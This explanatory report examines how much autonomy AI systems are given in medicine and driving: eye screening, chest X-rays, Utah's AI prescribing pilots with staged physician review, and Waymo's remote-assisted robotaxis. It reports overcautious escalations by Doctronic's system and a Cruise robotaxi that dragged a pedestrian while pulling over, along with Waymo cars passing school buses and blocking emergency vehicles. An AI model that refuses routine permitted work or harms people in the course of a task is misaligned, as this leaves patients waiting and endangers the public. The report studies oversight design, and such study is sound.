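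*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda that comes closer to isolating the effect of a quick answer. The trial included 275 patients whom an AI system had marked for referral, who either heard immediately or waited for a human grader. Of those told immediately, 51.5 per cent attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6 per cent of those who waited. The difference was only just statistically significant. Both trials counted appointments, which help patients only if they lead to treatment that saves their sight.

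Evidence from ordinary use shows a smaller effect in the same direction. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* covers more than 17,000 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins Medicine. From 2019 to 2021, the share having an annual eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the AI exam than at those that didn't. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the adopting clinics and fell slightly at the others. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the clinics weren't chosen at random and the pandemic began during the period.

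Few American patients have had the exam, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024), which tracked its billing code, 92229. Accounts of the study's figures differ. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that fewer than 5 per cent of diabetic patients received eye imaging of any kind, while a 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, puts AI screening alone at no more than 5 per cent. The maker reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system, and by mid-2026 the FDA had authorised three such products, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Harvard Public Health lists insurance coverage, technical obstacles and the work of fitting AI into clinics among the reasons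 medical AI in general has been adopted slowly.

### Chest X-rays: reporting only the clearest cases

IDx-DR gives a result for every patient with usable photographs, including borderline cases. Oxipit's ChestLink reports a chest X-ray by itself only when its confidence that the X-ray is normal is very high, and leaves the rest to radiologists. It was the first product of its kind to receive a CE mark, the certification that medical devices need for sale in the EU.

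*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* shows how such a rule can work with a different product, which scores an X-ray from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a normality score, so an X-ray whose highest abnormality score was 3 got 97. They counted an X-ray as normal if its normality score was above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the software misclassifies fewer abnormal X-rays as normal, but radiologists have more normal ones to read.

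Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report that software tuned for this task has reached sensitivities above 99 per cent, but with specificities of only 28 to 67 per cent. These figures cover the technology in general, not ChestLink alone. If a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 400 are abnormal, software with 99 per cent sensitivity wrongly reports 4 of the abnormal ones as normal. It correctly clears between 168 and 402 of the 600 normal ones. Radiologists still have to read about 600 to 830 of the 1,000, and between one in 100 and one in 43 of the X-rays that nobody reads is abnormal.

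Nash and colleagues, who are British clinicians, see promise in the idea because the UK is short of radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. They also raise many objections. The first is that doctors don't agree on what "normal" means. An X-ray that would be unremarkable in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease could be worrying in a young one. They want the profession or regulators to set a definition before anyone uses the software, and makers to publish the one they trained it on.

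A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is truly normal, and the software may not take that history into account. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the doctor who ordered the X-ray can still ask for a radiologist's opinion. This leaves the decision to a doctor who has just received a report of "normal", so it will work best for patients whose symptoms are hard to ignore.

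Radiologists also worry about their own skills. If software takes away the easy cases, they spend the day on difficult ones, which tires them more and may shift their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees would lose the practice they need to call an X-ray normal with confidence. Hospitals could mix some normal X-rays back into the workload and build teaching sets for trainees, though this would use up some of the time saved.

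The same X-rays could help with monitoring. Software can get worse when a hospital changes its equipment or its patients change, and once radiologists stop reading the cleared X-rays, nobody is left to notice. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists reread a random selection. The selection would have to be large, because if one cleared X-ray in 100 is wrong, rereading 300 turns up about three errors, too few to tell whether the error rate has doubled.

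Nash and colleagues find no established framework for liability. Makers of radiology software typically state that the clinician who uses it is responsible for every decision, which is hard to apply when no clinician has seen the image. Some people would hold the maker responsible, as IDx accepted for its eye exam, and others would hold the hospital responsible. The question doesn't yet arise in the UK, where radiation rules require a human to sign off each report. Patients may not want that to change soon. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5 per cent endorsed letting it work autonomously.

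## Prescribing by AI in Utah

State and federal laws in the United States let only licensed medical professionals prescribe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October 2025 Utah agreed to waive some of its rules for one company, Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. The system is meant to send renewals straight to a pharmacy, with doctors checking them only afterwards. In late June 2026 a doctor still approved every renewal first.

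The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, though its title still includes the word "Draft". The office, which Utah's legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend a rule for one company to learn whether the rule should change. It does this jointly with the agency that enforces the rule, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing.

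### One request, step by step

Suppose a man of 60 in a rural county takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and his prescription has run out. He could wait for an appointment, or he could use Doctronic's website:

1. The software tells him that he is dealing with AI, how Doctronic will use his data, and how to complain to the state.
2. An outside identity service confirms who he is, which also stops people from collecting extra refills through several accounts.
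3. He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to his identity. If it can't, it tells him so and gives him an email address for technical support.
4. The system queries Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If a newer prescription turns up, perhaps for a higher dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
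5. The chatbot asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
6. The system compares his answers with clinical guidelines. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

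The fifth step relies heavily on what the man knows and chooses to mention, whereas a temperature sensor in a data centre gives a reading whether or not anyone asks for it. If his kidneys have begun to fail and he hasn't noticed, the pharmacy records won't show it.

### The drug list and the name on the prescription

The original list of medicines the system could renew had 192 entries, and the state has since removed two: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache remedy containing butalbital. The list excludes controlled substances and injections. The system can't start a new medicine or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of renewals.

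Some of these limits are hard stops that prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report after about three months. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

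The remaining drugs are common, but they include apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. Renewing these prescriptions may be routine, but a wrong renewal could badly harm a patient.

Every renewal carries a physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents this as a safeguard because it puts an accountable practitioner behind every order. But the agreement weakens that safeguard considerably. The Division promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the AI system if the physician's only role in the renewal is as its named prescriber and they have no direct contact with the patient or other providers. An injured patient can still sue, but the physician's licence is not at risk, so the physician loses a strong reason to be careful about renewals issued in their name.

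### Three stages of permission

The agreement gives the system more permission as evidence accumulates:

- **Prior approval.** For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- **Full retrospective review.** For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- **Sampling.** From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

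When the system no longer needs prior approval, it moves from level 5 (acting after approval) to about level 7 (acting, then informing someone) on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The state later made that move harder. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group rather than 250 in total, and only with the office's approval.

Prior approval by physicians lasted well into 2026. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians were still approving the renewals, and a letter of 25 June from the American College of Physicians (2026) describes the same arrangement. In late November, the state's FAQ still gave the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026. It said the office would decide on any continuation and announced neither an extension nor a move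 to the next stage, so it is unclear whether the pilot continued past its first year. The tool went live only in January 2026, leaving about nine months of use within the original term.

Some news reports described the plan as if it were already in effect. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". Doctors had still been approving the renewals less than two weeks earlier. The wording is easier to understand from the patient's side, since a patient could get a renewal without speaking to a doctor.

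### The first five months of data

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician found renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

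The system escalated the remaining 28 per cent of requests. Physicians judged 69 per cent of those escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| System recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| System recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 22 |
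| System escalates, physician finds this appropriate | 193 |
| System escalates, physician finds this overly cautious | 87 |

If prior approval had not been required, the system would have sent all 720 recommended renewals to pharmacies, including the 22 for which two physicians wanted more information. Those 22 were not necessarily dangerous. In the first months, Doctronic graded its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

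One weakness of the results is that neither Fierce Healthcare, which calls the sample small, nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If the 91 per cent came from 100 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from 84 to 95 per cent, while 500 renewals would narrow the range to between 88 and 93 per cent.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, whereas the eye-screening trial used outside graders. The Doctronic physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might have had no way to notice and would have agreed with its decision.

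The 97 per cent figure is also biased in the system's favour. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the score. Doctronic could balance the check by also sending a second physician some of the renewals the first had approved and counting how many the second would have held back.

Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. If so, many of the disagreements between physicians and the system may reflect ordinary differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the system. According to the slides, an independent evaluation had begun, which should be more informative than Doctronic's own figures.

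Overcaution is also a problem, because patients wait longer and physicians get cases they didn't need to see. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the state, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, welcomed overcaution in a new system and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

### What 250 clean cases can show

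Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up yet. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives a rough upper limit on that rate.

If each renewal has a probability p of failing, and failures are independent, the chance of no failures in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

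(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If 250 cases include no serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to establish that. At the limit, 10,000 unsupervised renewals would include about 120 serious failures.

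If there were also no failures among the next 1,000 patients, the limit would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24 per cent. It would take about 30,000 cases without a failure to show with the same confidence that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 goes seriously wrong.

This is why it matters that cases are counted by medication group. Under the original rule, perhaps only ten of the first 250 patients would have been taking blood thinners, and a clean record for ten patients gives a limit of 26 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut is a little off with numbers this small.) The system could still have begun renewing blood thinners on its own, based on 240 other patients who mostly took drugs like antacids and blood-pressure pills. Under the new rule, a clean record over 250 cases gives each group its own limit of 1.2 per cent. If the groups are the nine classes on the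 drug list, the whole list needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions rather than 250.

The calculation depends on later cases resembling the earlier ones. But under the agreement, Doctronic is expected to keep updating the system during the pilot. A version tuned to approve more would approve cases that the earlier version escalated, and the 250 clean cases would provide little evidence about those.

It also assumes that someone notices every failure. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal once it becomes aware of the harm, but it may never learn that a patient had a bleed three weeks later if the patient goes to an emergency department where the staff don't know of the company.

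### Objections from doctors and the state's replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live, and in April it asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without being reassessed may spend months or years on outdated treatment. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also objected to treating renewal as low-risk administrative work.

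The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a physician was still checking every renewal. This is a good reason not to stop the pilot in its first stage, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about refills without a clinician's reassessment. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

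The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals in the later stages until there is independent evidence that they are safe. It argued that high agreement with physicians is not enough, because the system might still miss something clinically important or work less well for some groups of patients. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to trust a system's output too readily. Such bias in the reviewing physicians would raise the agreement rate, which the state uses to decide when physicians can step back.

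Critics also objected that the system doesn't require a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses this objection and gives a quite damaging account of what the system might miss. Pharmacy records show which prescriptions a patient has filled, but they don't reliably show a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug.

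The office's main defence is that ordinary care often works with no more information. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill of many medicines when they can't reach the prescriber. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and in some clinics a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Requiring full records would hold the AI system to a standard that doctors often don't meet. It would also shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

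The comparison with ordinary care is fair but limited, as the office itself recognizes. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. A patient's history also matters most in long-term treatment, which is the kind the pilot renews.

The office considered three options: require access to records or a free video visit, encourage one or the other, or change nothing. It chose the second, under which Doctronic would recommend both measures to patients on their first or second visit and record why any declined.

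Two of the arguments for this choice look weak. The office relies partly on the physician who reviews every renewal before it goes out, but that review ends with the first stage. The office also writes that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposes that Doctronic should have current laboratory results on file before renewing three drugs on the list that affect clotting, and a blood test on file for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug also on the list. The proposals are sensible. For the three clotting drugs, the chatbot would also ask about bleeding and planned surgery before every refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician.

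Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, found little evidence of the system's performance before launch and no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's terms of service also disclaimed liability. The state has since published data and begun an outside evaluation, which at least partly meets the objections about evidence.

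The office largely agreed with Mello on liability. Doctronic's terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

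This brings Doctronic closer to the position that the maker of IDx-DR accepted voluntarily, but it doesn't settle who would lose a lawsuit. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided this, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

Mello also worries that patients will lose a reason to see a doctor. An expiring prescription brings them in, and the doctor can use the visit to check on other problems. The limit on consecutive renewals preserves some of these visits, though how many depends on the number of renewals the system allows for each drug.

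Mello's last concern is scope creep, in which a company significantly changes a tool after it has been accepted, with less scrutiny than at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add some injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Under the agreement, it can't renew drugs that aren't on the list, so it needs the state's written consent to add any. The consent requirement is a real check, but a much less demanding one than a new clinical trial.

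### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and authorised an AI system from Nolla Health, a company that treats acne, to issue first prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), a patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. In 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

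Nolla's system has a harder job than Doctronic's. When Doctronic renews a prescription, a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has been taking it. Nolla's system has to make the diagnosis and choose the drug itself, so the state lets it prescribe only mild treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin or azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Fixed rules block or escalate cases in which the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

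The early checks are stricter as well. Two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a tenth of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involved an escalation or a side effect. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

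The state can also tighten oversight again. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and after a report, physicians must immediately resume reviewing every prescription. This resembles the fallback in Google's cooling system, except that it starts after a patient has been hurt. It protects later patients, but only if someone connects the harm to the app.

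A third company, Legion Health, has the refill pilot with the strictest targets. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the pilot needs more than 98 per cent agreement in its first 250 cases, which allows four disagreements, and more than 99 per cent in the next 1,000, which allows nine. Its system must hand a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

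| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals | Renewals | First prescriptions for acne |
| Prior approval | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Review of every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | 10% a month |
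| Agreement needed | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's first-reviewer agreement of 91 per cent would fail both of the other companies' tests. Its 97 per cent figure would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. The comparison is rough, because the companies may count disagreements differently and their patients have different conditions. But it shows why it matters to choose the threshold and the way of measuring agreement before the results come in.

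Meeting the thresholds also does little to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, if 100 acne patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. That would be alarming for a blood thinner, but it matters less for a skin cream, mainly because decades of use give good reason to think the real rate is much lower.

### Should AI systems need a medical licence?

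Utah's waivers apply only to state rules. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot. An agency spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. IDx-DR, which only reports on photographs, had to pass a trial before anyone could sell it. Doctronic's system handles the prescription itself, but much of the evidence on it is being gathered from patients who are already using it.

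Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, "whether or not we want to call it that". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but thinks AI systems should meet rigorous common standards, comparable to the years of training and testing doctors go through before they can practise.

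The state is considering something similar. One long-term model in its slides for the medical board follows a doctor's career. The Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would keep enforcing standards afterwards. The pilots' stages already resemble a residency, in which a junior doctor works under close supervision and gradually earns more independence. Other models in the slides would keep AI under a physician's oversight, rely on structured clinical trials, or monitor each system throughout its life.

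The analogy with doctors is weak because an AI system might pass the same exams and still miss an obvious warning sign, and its maker can change it overnight. A doctor who passes has shown broad competence that usually carries over to unfamiliar cases and changes little from month to month. A licence for AI would therefore probably have to cover a particular version and task. Utah's agreements partly do this by naming one company, one product and a defined set of tasks.

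Pressure to widen those tasks is growing. Utah had about 40 new proposals for healthcare pilots to evaluate when it prepared the slides. The federal health research agency ARPA-H has launched a programme called ADVOCATE to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease, Fierce Healthcare reports. Managing heart failure, for example, often means changing doses as the patient's condition changes. To do this alone, an agent would need a permission that Utah has so far withheld from all its refill pilots.

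## Driverless taxis and their remote human helpers

A self-driving car steers and brakes far too often for a person to approve each action. For years the human check was a driver in the front seat who could take the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries passengers with nobody in that seat. By September 2026 it offered public rides in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). People still help the cars, but remotely, and some of them are on another continent.

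### From a human backup to a safe stop

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | Who drives | Who copes when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | The human |
| 1 | The human, with help on either steering or speed | The human |
| 2 | Software steers and sets the speed while the human watches the road | The human, at once |
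| 3 | Software, in certain conditions | The human, when the software asks |
| 4 | Software, in certain conditions | The software |
| 5 | Software, in all conditions | The software |

Many cars on sale have Level 2 features. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising such a car is monotonous, so attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. At Level 3, the human can stop watching but must be ready to take over. Under the standard's earlier edition (SAE International, 2016), the software is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover, so that someone reading a book has time to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel.

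At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If the software can't continue, it must bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, such as parked at the kerb. A Level 4 car can therefore travel empty or with a passenger asleep in the back, which a Level 3 car cannot. The standard treats driving and coping with failure as separate abilities, so a system could drive very well and still be Level 3.

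A Level 4 system works only within its operating limits, which the car industry calls its *operational design domain*. These are the conditions its makers designed it for, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. If a snowstorm begins and snow is outside the domain, a Level 3 system would alert the driver to take over, whereas a Level 4 system has to get itself safely off the road.

A car's level of automation describes its design and doesn't measure its safety. Waymo and its former rival Cruise both ran driverless cars in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's early cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers there, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The comparison is based on only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

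### How Waymo adds a city

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) draws on 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators at the wheel. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started it on a limited basis in Austin in 2024.

A new city now goes through much the same stages in a few months:

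1. Waymo maps the streets. For its planned German launch, this was to start within weeks of the announcement, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).
2. The software drives with a specialist at the wheel.
3. The specialist gets out, and the cars carry only employees.
4. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list.
5. Anyone with the app can order a ride.

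In early July 2026, Waymo was about to remove the specialists in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Eight weeks later, its service was open to the public in three of those cities. In Dallas, Waymo took about six months to expand from invited riders to the general public.

A driverless taxi needs separate permission for each type of road. When Waymo opened Dallas to everyone in August, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, the last step before taking passengers on them. A new vehicle model also goes back to an earlier stage, so specialists sit in the Hyundai cars that Waymo is adding to its fleet. Utah has a similar rule for medicines, under which an AI system must earn its independence separately for each group.

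Waymo's expansions can be large. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California, a state regulator has to approve some expansions, and in August it let Waymo enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo judges its own readiness with a *safety case*, a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) compares the software with a competent, careful driver in the same conditions, because almost any system would look good beside people driving at their worst.

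### The human as adviser

When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, such as a half-closed road, it can ask for *remote assistance*:

1. The software sends a question to a human agent.
2. The agent answers it, marks a road as closed, picks a lane or, in the hardest cases, draws a path for the car to consider.
3. The software weighs the advice against what the sensors detect, and the car either follows it or doesn't.
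4. If the car is still stuck, a roadside crew comes and moves it by hand.

The software controls the steering and brakes throughout. Waymo (2024) explains that a car may stay stopped despite an agent's advice if the software determines that stopping is safest. Motional, another developer, has a similar arrangement and ranks requests by urgency. In these taxis, a person advises and the software decides, the reverse of most of the systems described so far.

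In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars that was driving over four million miles a week. That works out to one agent for every 43 cars, which is more than anyone could supervise at once, and the agents aren't meant to. In a letter to Congress quoted by Futurism, Waymo describes the agents' answers as advice that the driving system can "use or reject".

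How freely the software can reject advice depends on why it asked for help. If a remote agent draws a path through a fence, the software can reject the path because the car's sensors can detect the fence. But if the software asks what an object is because it can't tell, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to wait. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

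The car would have behaved correctly if it had not asked for remote help. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus, much as Nolla's acne pilot requires two physicians at first.

Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). In November 2025 Waymo completed a software update to prevent them, but more followed. On 6 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened a new investigation into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 cars. A better detector would help in only some of these cases, because the car in January had already stopped.

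### When the fallback does the harm

A driverless car often has to move to reach a minimal risk condition, and moving can be dangerous. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, which is a sensible way to clear the lane after a minor side collision. It dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet. Later that month California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

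Cruise's fallback relied on the main software to determine what had just happened, which the backup controller in a Simplex design does not do. When the main software got this wrong, the fallback made the injury worse.

A Waymo crash in January 2026 went differently after the impact. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a nine-year-old girl ran out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. The girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. The car blocked the lane until then, but that is a minor drawback if it lets a person look before the car moves again. The NTSB is still investigating, including the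 crash itself.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when the service was smaller, according to Future Transport-News.

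The cars managed well at first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals over the whole day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But as the power cut continued into the evening, more and more cars requested confirmation and the agents fell behind, a Waymo manager testified, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Cars waiting for an answer stood in the road.

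ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that Waymo data cited by city officials at a hearing showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. Video showed fire engines and buses stuck behind stalled cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The same surge delayed answers on the company's hotline for emergency crews, who in at least one case waited on hold for 53 minutes, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

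The staffing ratio helps to explain this. Suppose one agent serves 43 cars and each answer takes a minute. If each car asks once every two hours, the agent is busy about a third of the time, and a car rarely waits long. But if all 43 ask at once, the last one waits 43 minutes. With twice the staff, it would still wait over 20 minutes. Remote assistance is cheap because cars normally need help at different times, but in a power cut they all need it at once.

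Stanford CIS noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if each car requests help separately. A single car that stops and waits is fairly safe, but hundreds doing so can block a city's streets.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo eventually told its cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

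At a city hearing in March 2026, one official asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference and that it can bring in more agents as demand rises, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports. The Michigan office handled both the Austin bus and the Santa Monica crash, so agents can give advice from a distance. Extra agents help less if it takes an hour to bring them in. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo and the city agreed that the company relies too heavily on emergency crews to remove its cars.

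Waymo's main remedy for the overload of human checks was to have its cars request fewer of them. A software update alerts the cars to regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. Given the record of 7,000 crossings, this is probably the right change, though it means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions.

### Crash rates against human drivers

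Waymo publishes crash figures for 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers covering the same distance in those places would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had 3, or 95 per cent fewer.

Three is a small count, and it could have been one or eight by chance. A count of three would be unsurprising if the long-run average for that distance were anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.8 crashes. Dividing those limits by 58 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction of roughly 85 to 99 per cent. The table applies the same method to the other results. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they cover only chance variation in the robotaxis' crashes.

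| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Any airbag deployed | 82% | 77–85% |
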